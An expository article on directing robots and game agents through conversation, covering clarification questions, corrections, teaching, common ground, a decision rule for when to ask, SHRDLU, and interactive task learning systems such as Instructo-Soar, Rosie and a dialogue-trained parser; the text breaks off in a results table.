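# Natural language dialogue for specifying tasks to embodied agents and supervising them

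## What it means to direct an agent by conversation

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world through a robot or a game character. One way to direct such an agent is to talk with it, an idea that goes back at least to 1970, when Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. Besides saying what they want, the person may object or explain while the agent works, and the agent may ask questions. Some of what the person says may still matter days later.

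A household request such as "put the cup near me" leaves many details unspecified. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) uses nearly the same request to show why everyday behaviour is hard to score automatically. People can phrase and fulfil it in many ways, the colour of the cup usually makes no difference, and "near" has no agreed meaning. The request doesn't specify which cup to move if there are three, whether "near" means within arm's reach or merely on the same table, or what to do if the table is full (for example, move the plates or use the floor). People also leave out requirements they wouldn't think to mention. *Robots That Use Language* (Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, points out that a robot picking up a cup of water should keep the water in it, though the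 command never mentions water.

Task specification means telling an agent what outcome is wanted and within what limits, and it rarely ends with the first sentence. A human helper fills in the missing details from a lifetime of experience with everyday objects such as cups and tables. A robot also needs those details, and it can get some of them by talking.

### Four uses of dialogue

A person who says "Put the cup near me, but keep it away from the laptop" is specifying a task with a goal and a limit. The instruction doesn't say which cup the person wants, so the agent asks a clarification question, "The blue one or the white one?" If the person says "Further from the edge" while the arm is moving, that is a correction. The person can also teach the agent something to remember for later requests, such as "The blue one is mine, so bring that whenever I ask for my cup."

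These uses differ in what the words change, and so in how a researcher would test them. A specification changes the goal, and the researcher checks whether the outcome matches it. The answer to a clarification question changes the agent's estimate of the goal. Here the researcher has to count questions as well as successes, since an agent could avoid nearly every mistake by asking about everything. A correction changes a movement already under way. Teaching changes what the agent stores, which a researcher can test only through a later request.

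The border between correcting and teaching is blurry, and I mean that as a practical problem for whoever builds the robot.

 

"Further from the edge" could apply to this cup on this occasion or to every cup from now on. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue for the wider reading as a default. When a person pushes a robot away, they argue, the robot should change its current movement and also update its estimate of the person's general preferences. The person has to repeat instructions if the robot generalises too little, but a robot that generalises too much will treat a passing remark as a permanent rule.

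### From words to actions

Older designs use a semantic parser, a program that turns a sentence into a formal command or logical expression that a machine can execute. In the scheme Tellex and colleagues describe, the words "red block" become an expression that is true of anything that is both red and a block, and the robot then searches its model of the room for something that fits. This last step, tying words to the objects, places and actions they refer to, is called grounding. If two things fit, the robot has a clear reason to ask which one the person means.

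Many newer designs instead learn a policy, a rule that determines an agent's next action from what it observes and what people tell it. The policy is usually a trained network. Behavioural cloning trains it to copy recorded human actions. The Interactive Agents Team recorded pairs of people in a simulated house, where a "setter" gave instructions and a "solver" carried them out. The agent learned to imitate the solver.

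An agent trained only by copying has no measure of which attempts are better. Researchers therefore train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score the agent's behaviour, and then adjust the policy until its behaviour scores well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the scores only approximate what people would have judged, their accuracy limits how good the policy can become.

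A large language model (LLM) is a network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training, often including RLHF, teaches it to follow instructions and converse. On a robot, an LLM may break "put the cup near me" into steps for other software to perform. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and text and outputs robot or game actions directly, so it is itself a policy.

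### Other ways of telling a machine what to do

Language competes with several other channels, and each has its own price.

| Channel | What it conveys about the cup | What it costs the person | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed reward | A score for every outcome, such as the distance from cup to hand | An expert's time, before the robot starts | Situations the programmer did not foresee |
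| Demonstration | One complete, acceptable way to do it | Doing the task, or steering the robot through it | The robot must guess which features of the example mattered |
| Comparison of two behaviours | Which of two attempts is better | Watching both | Attempts too unlike each other to rank |
| Stop button | Halting now beats carrying on | Watching, and reacting in time | No hint of what to do instead |
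| Language | A goal, a limit or a general rule | A sentence, and perhaps an answer | Words that rest on things only one side perceives |

The Interactive Agents Team trained some agents on hand-coded rewards for tasks such as putting one object next to another. Those agents did well on the scripted tasks but struggled with requests from live people. Ranking one free-form session against another was also impractical, because each had its own room, conversation and tasks, so the team had raters mark moments of progress or error within a single session.

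Jeon and colleagues put all five channels into one formula. It treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people tend to choose what leads to better robot behaviour:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person chose, and the sum runs over every option c′ they could have chosen. The reward r measures how much the person values a behaviour, ψ translates an option into robot behaviour, and β sets how reliably people pick the best option. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to give more probability to rewards that would have made the person's choice sensible. With a stop button, the options are pressing it and doing nothing. Pressing translates to following the path so far and then standing still, while doing nothing translates to completing the planned path, so a press is evidence that standing still was better.

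Their example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it shows how much the channels differ. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the robot learns that walking on the rug is bad but nothing about the goal. A demonstration also reveals that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have shown a path that went elsewhere. The three words "avoid the rug" pick out every path that stays off it. But a robot that never moves would satisfy the literal meaning of an instruction like "do not go into the water". The formula counts against that reading, since a person who wanted a motionless robot would have said so. Bayesian methods of interpreting what speakers want start from this kind of reasoning.

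However, the robot needs to know which options the person was choosing from. In a comparison, both options are on the screen, but for a sentence, the options are everything the person might have said. Jeon and colleagues concede that a wrong guess about this set can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. They also found, in the environments they tested, that demonstrations taught the robot most at the start and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning, which is a reason to combine channels.

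*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used a game to compare telling with showing when people do the learning. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot character around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, without seeing the values. After each of ten rounds, a teacher who could see the values either typed messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. Some teachers could also see the learner's shapes and colours, while others saw only the values.

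When teacher and learner shared a view, mean final scores were similar for typed messages (100) and demonstrations (98). When their views differed, the mean was 105 with demonstrations but only 59 with messages, the same as players scored with no teacher. Teachers who could see the colours wrote rules about pink objects and circles, while those who could not resorted to remarks about the top left corner, which are little help once the layout changes.

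In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) found that language conveyed a rule more accurately than demonstration, and that the gap widened as the rule grew more complex. Learners who only watched tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. In a second experiment, hiding the shapes and colours from the teacher again made teaching by language much less effective, but left demonstration largely unaffected. A person talking to a robot is probably more like this teacher than they realise, because they cannot see which objects the robot's software has recognised.

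Still, as Tellex and colleagues note, language suits people who are untrained in using the robot, under strain, or busy with their hands and eyes; all three are true of a victim talking to a rescue robot. *The State of SLIVAR* (Kennington, 2021), a summary of workshops on spoken dialogue with robots, lists problems that speech adds: motor noise, changing acoustics, unfinished sentences, and phrases that refer to physical things nearby. A robot's appearance also leads people to expect abilities it may not have.

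### Common ground

The teachers who could not see the colours lacked what the psychologist Herbert Clark calls common ground: the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and take each other to share. In Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, uttering a sentence is only half of a contribution to a conversation. The other half is evidence that the listener has understood it. One of their examples has Alan ask Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. Until he confirmed, he had uttered a question without managing to ask her one. Understanding need not be perfect, only good enough for the purpose at hand, and the two people try to keep their *joint* effort low. A rough sentence that the listener can query often costs the pair less than a perfect one. On this account "put the cup near me" is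 a perfectly efficient instruction, provided that the listener can ask. (Psychologists call this process grounding as well, which is unfortunate, since roboticists use the word for tying words to things.)

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured how much dialogue reduces errors in following instructions. A director told a builder how to assemble ten small Lego models that only the director could see. When the two could talk but the director could not see the builder's blocks, 5% of the models contained an error. When the builder worked from a recording, 39% did, even though directors could take as long as they liked to record and builders could rewind. The experimenters gave the worst set of recorded instructions, which had produced ten wrong models out of ten, to a second builder, who got nine wrong. This single case suggests that a better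 listener cannot make up for bad instructions without being able to reply.

Pairs also did better when the director could see the builder's blocks, taking 90 seconds per model compared with 194 seconds when a barrier hid them. Builders would hold a block over a spot and wait for the director to say yes or no. A robot can similarly ask for confirmation without words by pausing its gripper above the table, in view of the person.

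Conversations with chat models show how dialogue goes when one side does little of this work. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of people talking with OpenAI's models and found that the assistants sought or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and the users in 6%. Humans playing the assistant in a comparison dataset clarified just as rarely, though on somewhat different tasks, which makes the 2% less damning. Misunderstandings tended to recur. The chance that a user's message signalled one was 12% at the outset and 30% if the user's previous message had done so. The logs come from older models, so the rates may well have changed.

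### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asks about everything is a nuisance, and one that never asks will sooner or later bring the wrong cup. The basic rule for choosing between them needs three numbers. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess about the request is right, L the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question, in the same units. Acting at once carries an expected loss of (1−p)L. Asking costs c and, if the answer settles the matter, nothing more. So the agent should ask when

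(1−p)L > c

Suppose choosing the wrong cup incurs a loss of L = 10 and asking a question incurs a loss of c = 1. If the robot has probability p = 0.8 of choosing the right cup, the expected loss from acting is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1, so the robot should ask. At p = 0.95 the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the robot should act without asking. The two options have equal expected loss at p = 1 − c/L, which is 0.9 here.

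That switching point rises with the stakes. If the cup holds boiling tea and the penalty for a mistake is 100, it rises to 0.99, and a robot that is 95% sure should ask after all. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize agents that ask whenever their confidence drops below a fixed level, because that level must be tuned for each task and doesn't reflect what is at risk. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four text-based domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

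The simple rule also assumes that every answer helps. Suppose an answer settles the matter only with probability q, and otherwise leaves the agent with its original guess. The test becomes q(1−p)L > c. With q = 0.4, the robot at p = 0.8 should not ask, because 0.8 is less than 1. The value of q depends largely on the question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that LLMs prompted to clarify either did so on every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. The agent must therefore decide which question to ask as well as whether to ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant simulates how much better it could act after hearing an answer, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with acting now. It did better on its tasks than the alternatives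 tested and asked fewer questions.

A harder problem is that the agent has to estimate p, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a robot puts its confidence at 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time. It calculates that acting would lose 0.5 on average, so the rule tells it to act. Acting actually loses 2 on average, while asking a question would lose only 1. Applying the rule more carefully cannot fix this, because the error is in the estimate. Someone has to check the agent's stated confidence against how often it is right. KnowNo, a system for deciding when a robot should ask for help, uses conformal prediction to do this.

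## SHRDLU: commands, questions and explanations in a world of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970. A person typed English on a teletype, and a television screen showed a simulated arm moving blocks and pyramids around a table that also held a box. Replies took 10 to 15 seconds on average. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) contains a dialogue of 44 typed inputs, with notes on what the program did at each step.

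Winograd was mainly interested in language and wanted something concrete to converse about, as he told Vendelø (2002) in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*. Another researcher was using airline reservations, which did not interest Winograd. Marvin Minsky, a leading figure in the laboratory, suggested children's stories, but Winograd doubted they were any simpler than stories for adults. He settled on blocks because colleagues were building real arms that moved them, although nobody ever connected a real arm to SHRDLU. He deliberately kept the subject small because understanding a sentence takes knowledge of what it is about, and a programmer could supply nearly everything about a table of blocks but not everything a person brings to a conversation.

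### Words as small programs

A parser worked out the grammatical structure of each sentence. Semantic routines turned that structure into a short program, and a deductive system ran the program against a store of facts such as "B1 is red" and "B1 supports B2". The programs were written in PLANNER, a language for stating goals. The system searches for facts or procedures that satisfy a goal, and when one option fails, it backs up and tries another.

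SHRDLU translated the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into five goals: find a block, check that it is red, check that its sides are equal, find a pyramid, and check that the block supports the pyramid. If the first block it tried was green, it went back for another. The same goals could serve a command, a question or a statement, and could also test whether a particular object fitted the description. SHRDLU thus contained an early semantic parser whose formal expressions were procedures the system could run.

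Winograd defined actions in the same way. To clear off an object, the program checked whether anything was on it, got rid of whatever it found, and checked again until the top was empty. Even "the" had a procedure, which looked for the one object the speaker could have in mind. "Pick up" meant grasp and lift for one block, but "pick up all of your toys" would have meant putting everything in the box.

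SHRDLU's parts worked on a sentence together rather than one after another. Given "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as the name of a single object. The semantic routines searched the scene, found no such pyramid, and sent the parser back to try "the blue pyramid" alone, which left "on the block in the box" as the destination. The sentence is ambiguous, but SHRDLU did not need to ask which reading was meant because only one fitted the scene. Ben-Avi, in the lecture notes *Shrdlu*, considers this flexible organisation to be what was new about the program.

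### Asking, assuming and learning

The second input in the dialogue was "grasp the pyramid". The scene contained three pyramids, so SHRDLU replied, "I don't understand which pyramid you mean." Three inputs later the person asked what was supporting "the pyramid", and SHRDLU answered because its previous reply had mentioned the blue pyramid in the box. SHRDLU therefore searched the conversation as well as the scene for a single referent. The first reply is incomplete as a clarification question because it offers no candidates, and the person moves on to something else.

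The person next told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and "put it into the box". "It" could have meant either block. SHRDLU printed its assumption that "it" meant the taller one and carried out the command. Reading a stated assumption takes the person less effort than answering a question, since silence counts as agreement. This approach works best where mistakes do little harm, because the person may not object until the wrong block is in the box.

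When the person asked how many things were "on top of green cubes", SHRDLU replied with a full question that offered two numbered readings, directly on the surface or anywhere on top. A pyramid on a red block that is itself on a green cube counts only under the second reading. SHRDLU had not needed to ask about the previous input, "put the littlest pyramid on top of it", because the context settled the meaning. Its question is far more precise than the vague ones that Li and colleagues got from language models, but only because Winograd had foreseen the ambiguity and written both paraphrases into the dictionary entry for "on". He does not describe any step that considers how serious a mistake would be. Whether SHRDLU asked depended on how clearly one reading was better than the others.

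The person also taught SHRDLU about ownership. It stored the fact "The blue pyramid is mine" and a rule that the person owned blocks that were not red but nothing that supported a pyramid. When asked whether the person owned anything in the box, SHRDLU listed the blue pyramid and also the blue block, whose ownership it had to infer from the rule.

The person could also teach SHRDLU new words. When the person began a question with "does a steeple", SHRDLU interrupted to report that it did not have the word. The person typed that a "steeple" is "a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid", and SHRDLU added this definition to its dictionary in the same form as the built-in ones. It could then search for objects that fit the description, and reported that the table held no steeples. Told to "build one", it treated the same description as a set of goals. It removed a red cube and two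 pyramids from a large green cube, then stacked the two green cubes and a tall red pyramid. The person could request this building task after defining only a noun because the definition used words that SHRDLU already had. SHRDLURN, a later blocks game, starts without any words.

None of the 44 inputs corrects a movement of the arm, so one of the main uses of dialogue with a robot is missing. Only the program makes corrections. When the person claimed that five blocks had stood to the left of the box, SHRDLU replied that there had been only four, and listed them. It had accepted the claims about ownership without question, but it could check any statement about location because its records of where things stood were complete.

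### Answers to "why?"

The person asked SHRDLU to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. A green pyramid was in the way, so the arm moved it. When the person later asked why it had picked up that pyramid, SHRDLU answered "to get rid of it", and when asked why again, "to clean off the red cube". The person kept asking why, and SHRDLU said that it had cleared the cube to put it on a large green cube, that it had done that to build the stack, and finally that it had built the stack "because you asked me to".

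SHRDLU took these answers from a record of its goals. Winograd explains the record with a simpler case, in which the arm is holding block B2 and receives an order to grasp B1:

| Goal | Goal or request that it served |
|---|---|
| Grasp B1 | The person's command |
| Get rid of B2 | Grasp B1 |
| Put B2 on the table | Get rid of B2 |
| Put B2 at a particular free spot | Put B2 on the table |
| Move the hand there | Put B2 at that spot |

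The answer to a "why" question about any goal is the entry on its right. Each further "why" moves up a row, until the chain ends at the person's own words. For a "how" question, SHRDLU listed the goals immediately below the one in question. The answers matched what the program had done because these were the goals that had driven the arm. In present agents, a network generates the reasoning text, which is not guaranteed to match what the agent did. In the abstract of his MIT report, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) credits the program with "a simple model of its own mentality".

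The model was very simple. SHRDLU kept only selected parts of its goals, and a list of goals can explain why the arm moved the pyramid but not why it chose one free spot over another. A person could ask SHRDLU what it had done, but it could not examine the procedures that determined what it was able to do, so the surest way to learn its abilities was to make it try. When asked whether a block could support a pyramid, it found an example on the table and answered yes. When asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, it found no example and replied "I don't know." The person then ordered it to stack up two pyramids. It tried, failed, and replied "I can't."

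### Clarification in a closed world

SHRDLU could decide when to ask for help by counting the objects that matched a description. If one object matched "the pyramid", it went ahead, and if three did and the conversation favoured none of them, it asked. Counting was enough because the program had a complete list of the objects on the table, with their true colours and positions, and nothing moved unless the arm moved it. The person saw the same scene on the screen, so neither side referred to things the other could not perceive, which had made the teachers fail in the experiments by Sumers and colleagues.

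SHRDLU could not miss an object or count one that wasn't there, but a robot with a camera can do both, because it has to count what its software detects. Suppose two cups stand on a real table and the software has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. It will then detect exactly one cup in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. A robot that follows SHRDLU's rule won't ask anything in those cases, because it has found a single match. If the person is equally likely to mean either cup, the robot will choose the wrong one in half of those cases, or 9% of all requests. If the software instead mistakes a reflection for a second cup, the robot will ask an unnecessary question.

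SHRDLU's vocabulary was also closed. It could identify "steeple" as a new word because the word wasn't in its dictionary. A learned policy has no such list to check, and may produce some action whether or not the word appeared in its training data. SHRDLU could also list the two readings of "on top of" in a short menu, but "near me" has no obvious division into options.

### How far the dialogue can be trusted

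In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) treated dialogue as the most obvious test of understanding. A sensible answer suggests that the listener understood the question, and an attempt to comply suggests that they understood the request. If you tell them a fact, you can check whether they later act on it. SHRDLU passes all three tests in the published dialogue, and "steeple" is an example of the last.

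In the same lecture he warned that people read their own ideas of understanding into a program's replies. His example was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist, which matched simple patterns of words. If a user typed "I am therefore I think", it would ask how long the user had been "therefore you think".

SHRDLU did far more to produce its replies than ELIZA did. Still, the dialogue was a carefully prepared demonstration. Winograd (1991), in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, recalled working through it line by line. He thought SHRDLU would probably have answered a new question that was close in form and content to one in the dialogue, but nobody had tried to make it usable by another person who wanted to move blocks around. So there are no trials with outside users, and no figures for how often SHRDLU misunderstood people or asked needless questions.

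SHRDLU is difficult to check today. Hesse (2025) found in *SHRDLU* that the surviving demonstration program replays recorded dialogue and block movements. The recordings come from real outputs, but the surviving source code only partly reproduces them. *SHRDLU resurrection*, a web page about a revived version, advises users to rephrase inputs that fail. For instance, the revived version accepts the request to stack several blocks if the user leaves out "will you please", but it stacks only two.

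Hesse also ran the inputs from Winograd's website through several systems, scoring each out of 41. A student translation of SHRDLU's old source code into Common Lisp, a later dialect of its programming language, scored 13. Two OpenAI language models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-pro, scored 32 and 38. Like SHRDLU, they needed no vision, since they received the scene as a text listing, and they had the same basic arm movements. Hesse calls the scoring ad hoc and ran each system only once. The translation's low score probably reflects the version of the source it was based on, so it is a poor guide to what the program could do in 1970. GPT-5-pro took almost five and a half hours for the whole dialogue, or about eight minutes per request.

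### Winograd's own objections

Winograd was already critical of the program in the 1973 chapter. He pointed out that people can make sense of the list "skid, crash, hospital" with no grammar to guide them, whereas SHRDLU called its semantic routines only when the parser had begun to find some structure. He also thought the program largely ignored that conversation takes place between two intelligent people, each trying to work out what the other means.

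In Winograd's example, a person says they dropped a bottle of Coke on the table "and it broke". If they have just asked for the tool box, "it" is the table, since tools can't mend a bottle. If they asked for furniture polish, "it" is the bottle, and the spilled drink has damaged the table's surface. Grammar can't settle which one broke, and facts about tables and bottles help only if the listener also considers why the speaker wants the item. SHRDLU had a small part of this ability. If one interpretation of a question was something the person could already answer from their own earlier sentences, the program assumed they meant something else. Winograd admitted that such rules covered only a tiny part of what a listener needs to know.

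Extending these methods to a much larger world also looked unpromising. In a passage that Hesse quotes, the Lighthill report, a British review of artificial intelligence published a few years after SHRDLU, predicted that the number of combinations would explode.

Winograd later gave up the approach. With Fernando Flores, he wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which disputes the assumption that human intelligence is similar in nature to programs that manipulate symbols. When Vendelø interviewed him in 2000, Winograd expected applications to keep improving through heavy computation and statistics, a subject he said nobody in the MIT laboratory had studied in his day. The scores of the GPT models fit that forecast well, but they don't support his other view, that a productive science of artificial intelligence would have to wait for advances in biology.

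By then he had moved into human-computer interaction, the study of how to design systems that people can use. He had started out wanting to model human language and to make computers easier to use, but had come to see that ordinary language was not necessarily the way to do the second.

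## Teaching a robot new tasks and new words by talking to it

SHRDLU could build a "steeple" once a person had defined the noun, but a household robot would also have to learn verbs. In *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*, Chai, Cakmak and Sidner imagine a couple who ask their new robot to "grind the onion". The robot doesn't know the verb and asks for help, so one of them tells it to halve the onion, put both halves in the blender and press the top button to turn it on. The robot follows the instructions, observes what happens to the onion, and can then grind a carrot too. Researchers call this interactive task learning.

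The hard part is generalizing from the onion to the carrot. A robot that only recorded the lesson would look for an onion next time. It has to work out which details are part of grinding and which were specific to that lesson, and the person is unlikely to tell it. John Laird and his students at the University of Michigan have worked on this problem since the early 1990s. Their agents build an explanation of why each instruction helped and keep only the details that the explanation depends on.

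### Instructo-Soar learns to pick things up

*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) described Instructo-Soar, a program that controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. It was written in Soar, a framework for building agents out of if-then rules. When a Soar agent's rules don't determine what to do next, it reaches an impasse and works on that problem separately. It then saves the solution as a new rule so that the same impasse doesn't arise again. When Instructo-Soar reached an impasse in its work, it asked the instructor for help.

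At first, the robot could move to a table, move its arm and open or close its hand, and it could predict many of the effects of these actions. It had no procedure for picking things up. When the instructor told it to "pick up the red block", the program created a new action with one empty slot, for the object, and asked how to perform it. The instructor sent it to the yellow table and told it to move its arm above the block. The arm was too low for that, so the program asked again and the instructor told it to move up. In three more instructions, the instructor told it to lower the arm, close the hand and raise the arm, and then said that the action was finished.

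The program still had to infer the goal of "pick up". It provisionally treated every change since the command as part of the goal: the robot was at the yellow table, its hand held the block, and the hand and block were in the air. It showed this list to the instructor, who could remove the condition about the yellow table.

So far the program could repeat only the exact lesson. To learn something more general, it went back in memory to the moment of the command and simulated the instructions one after another, using its predictions of what each would do. If the simulation reached the goal, the program kept the facts that the predictions had relied on and dropped the others. "Move to the yellow table" became roughly this rule:

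*If the task is to pick up a small object, the object is on a table and the hand is open, move to that table.*

The rule omitted the table's colour because no prediction depended on it. The object's size became a condition, although the instructor had never mentioned it, because the hand could grasp only small things. With similar rules for the other steps, the robot could pick up a green block without another lesson.

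Huffman and Laird give a neater example of the same reasoning. Someone tells a robot to hold an office door open by picking up a red block and dropping it next to the door. The object has to be heavy enough to hold the door, but it doesn't have to be red or even a block, so the robot should learn to look for anything it can lift that weighs more than, say, five pounds. If it just memorised the instruction, it would reject suitable objects that weren't red and accept red blocks that were too light.

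An instructor could also state limits and give reasons for them. When the instructor told Instructo-Soar never to grasp red blocks, it asked why, and the instructor replied that red blocks are explosive.

The method depends on the program's knowledge of cause and effect. Huffman and Laird tested this by removing a group of facts, including the fact that the hand holds a block after closing around it. Without these facts, the simulated lesson never reached its goal, so the program had to guess which conditions mattered. Unless the instructor corrected the guess, the resulting rule applied to every block, including those too large to grasp, but only to blocks.

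When the program explained the whole "pick up" lesson at once by simulating it, the robot stood still for about 11 seconds. The program could instead explain one instruction each time it repeated the task. This cut the longest pause to about two seconds, but the program then generalised only one step per repetition, starting from the last. A nine-step procedure for moving one block to the left of another took nine repetitions to generalise this way. It took six when the instructor taught it as a set of smaller tasks, even though that lesson contained 13 instructions. The instructor did not have to repeat the instructions, because the program remembered them.

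### Rosie stores a cylinder

Rosie, a later agent from the same group, controls a real robotic arm that moves foam blocks around a table. Areas of the table stand for a pantry, stove, rubbish bin and kitchen table. *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) describes a lesson for Rosie that begins when the instructor types "Store the red cylinder".

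When Rosie finds no entry for "store" in its memory, it saves the verb with a slot for the object and asks, "What is the goal of the task?" The instructor answers that the red cylinder is in the pantry and the pantry is closed. Rosie builds a representation of the table in that state, checks that each part of the description holds, and saves a rule for recognising when it has finished storing something. Because Rosie asks for the goal at the start, it doesn't have to guess which changes mattered, as Instructo-Soar did.

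Rosie then asks what to do next. The instructor tells it to open the pantry, and it does so and asks again. The instructor tells it to move the cylinder to the pantry, then to close the pantry, and then says "You are done."

Rosie now recalls the table as it was when it first asked for help and simulates the instructions from there. It works out why each one brought the goal closer. Closing the pantry, for example, completes the goal once the object is inside, so Rosie keeps the following rule:

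*If the task is to store an object, the object is in the pantry and the pantry is open, close the pantry.*

The rule is not specific to red cylinders. Rosie decides what to generalise partly from how the person phrased the command. It replaces anything named in the command with a slot, so any object can take the place of "the red cylinder". The pantry came up only in the answers, so Rosie treats it as part of what "store" means. This approach fails when the right place depends on the object. Mohan and Laird point out that Rosie could not learn to use the same verb for putting eggs in one place and rice in another.

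Because the rules refer to the current state of the table, Rosie does not have to replay the lesson in order. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) reports that Rosie skips opening the pantry if it is already open. Rosie also leaves out unnecessary steps. After a lesson in which the instructor had it put a cylinder in the pantry, pick it up again and then put it in the bin, Rosie learned to put the cylinder directly in the bin.

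### How much a second lesson needs

The instructor typed six messages to teach "store". Mohan and colleagues then gave the agent randomly chosen versions of each task it had learned, and it did them correctly. Their analysis of the rules showed that one lesson covered every version of a task, including 16 combinations of object and place for "move". But the table could start in only two to four relevant states.

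Mohan and Laird's test was harder. The table could start in 16 states, and for each task Rosie went through a series of episodes with random commands, asking for an instruction whenever it got stuck. Most of the questions came in the first few episodes. The second or third episode could still require some teaching, probably because the table had started in a state that the earlier ones had not covered. For "place", which had 128 possible commands, the number of interactions fell to one per episode after six episodes, and that one was presumably the command itself. Rosie took longer to cover all the commands for "cook" when the researchers stopped it from replacing named objects with slots.

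Earlier lessons also shortened later ones. "Store", "cook" and "stack" all involve picking something up and putting it down, so an agent that had already learned "place" needed less instruction for each. An agent that knew no words for objects or positions had to learn "blue", "cylinder" and "in" during its lesson on "store". The agent started these smaller lessons itself, so the teacher didn't have to remember what it knew.

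Rosie could also look for the steps itself by simulating sequences of actions before asking. When it searched four actions ahead, it found the whole procedure for "store" without asking for any steps, but took much longer. The search depth was fixed. Rosie did not weigh further search against interrupting the person, as the decision rule for clarification questions would require. Mohan and Laird left that for future work.

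These results come from simulation, though a sample of the lessons gave consistent results on the real arm. They are weak evidence about ordinary users, because the agent always received an appropriate answer. Mohan and Laird assumed that instructors make no mistakes, and Rosie had no way to recover from a wrong lesson, such as accidentally being told that stored food belongs in an *open* pantry.

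Rosie's original tasks also had to end in a particular state, which ruled out patrolling a building. *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks* (Mininger and Laird) added procedures for tasks that have no obvious goal or that the agent knows too little to plan. In the later *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (Mininger and Laird, 2022), Rosie learned through instruction to patrol a simulated barracks, a task with branches, loops and subtasks.

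### A robot that learns from confirmed commands

Unlike Rosie, which learns what to do when it hears a verb, a robot at the University of Texas at Austin has three fixed actions and learns the many ways people ask for them. It can go to a room, deliver an object to a person, or move an object from one room to another. *Jointly Improving Parsing and Perception for Natural Language Commands through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the robot uses conversations about these errands as training data.

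The robot's semantic parser turns a command into an action and the things it involves, such as the object, recipient and destination. For each of these, the robot keeps a list of possibilities with probabilities. It asks about whatever it is least sure of, either with an open question ("What should I deliver to Bob?") or by checking its best guess. After each answer, it averages its old probabilities with new ones based on the answer. If two open questions about the same item don't settle it, the robot can show pictures for the person to scroll through. The conversation ends when the person has confirmed every part of the command.

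Once the person confirms what they meant, the robot can match their earlier phrases to it. If someone says "go to the middle lab", later calls it "the lab in the middle", and finally confirms a room on the map, the robot can link both phrases to that room without anyone having to label them. If someone refers to "bob's office" and confirms the office that belongs to Robert, the robot can infer that "bob" is another name for Robert.

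A parser can't learn much from a phrase paired with a physical object, however, because the next user may have a different object in mind. It needs the logical expression that connects the two. The robot therefore lists possible readings of the phrase and keeps those that could pick out the confirmed object. It scores each one by adding two numbers:

score = parser's log-probability for the reading + ln(confidence that the reading picks out the confirmed object)

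In one worked example, a person says "the heavy mug" and confirms the second of two objects.

| Reading of "the heavy mug" | Parser's log-probability | Confidence in the confirmed object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heavy thing | −1.0 | 0.636 | −1.45 |
| The mug | −1.2 | 0.889 | −1.32 |
| The thing that is heavy and a mug | −1.2 | 0.982 | −1.22 |

The parser alone would have ignored "mug", but the complete reading identifies the confirmed object much more reliably and gets the highest score. The robot adds the phrase and this reading to the parser's training data. A mistaken confirmation would produce a mistaken training pair, so the team assumed users were cooperative and truthful. They also discarded a phrase such as "the lab" if different people had confirmed different rooms for it.

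Words such as "heavy" must also be connected to the senses. The robot had used its arm to grasp, lift, drop and push 32 household objects, among other actions, while recording images, sounds and the effort in its joints. When the robot encounters a new word that resembles words it knows for physical properties, it asks whether the new word describes a property, and then whether it means the same as a known word. It learned this way that people used "tall" for objects it knew as "long". If no known word fits, it asks for examples among the objects nearby.

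### Before and after learning

Sixteen graduate students supplied the first commands, and the team spent about two hours turning these into a starting vocabulary and 44 training examples. The team then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to talk with a simulated version of the robot. Workers saw each errand as pictures, so that the instructions would not suggest words to them. The robot trained on conversations with 558 workers in three rounds. Another 284 workers, who had not taken part in the training, each tested one of three versions of the robot. The first had learned nothing, the second had learned only words for objects, and the third had also retrained its parser.

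| Errand | Questions before learning | After learning object words | After also retraining the parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a room | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Deliver an object | 13.3 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
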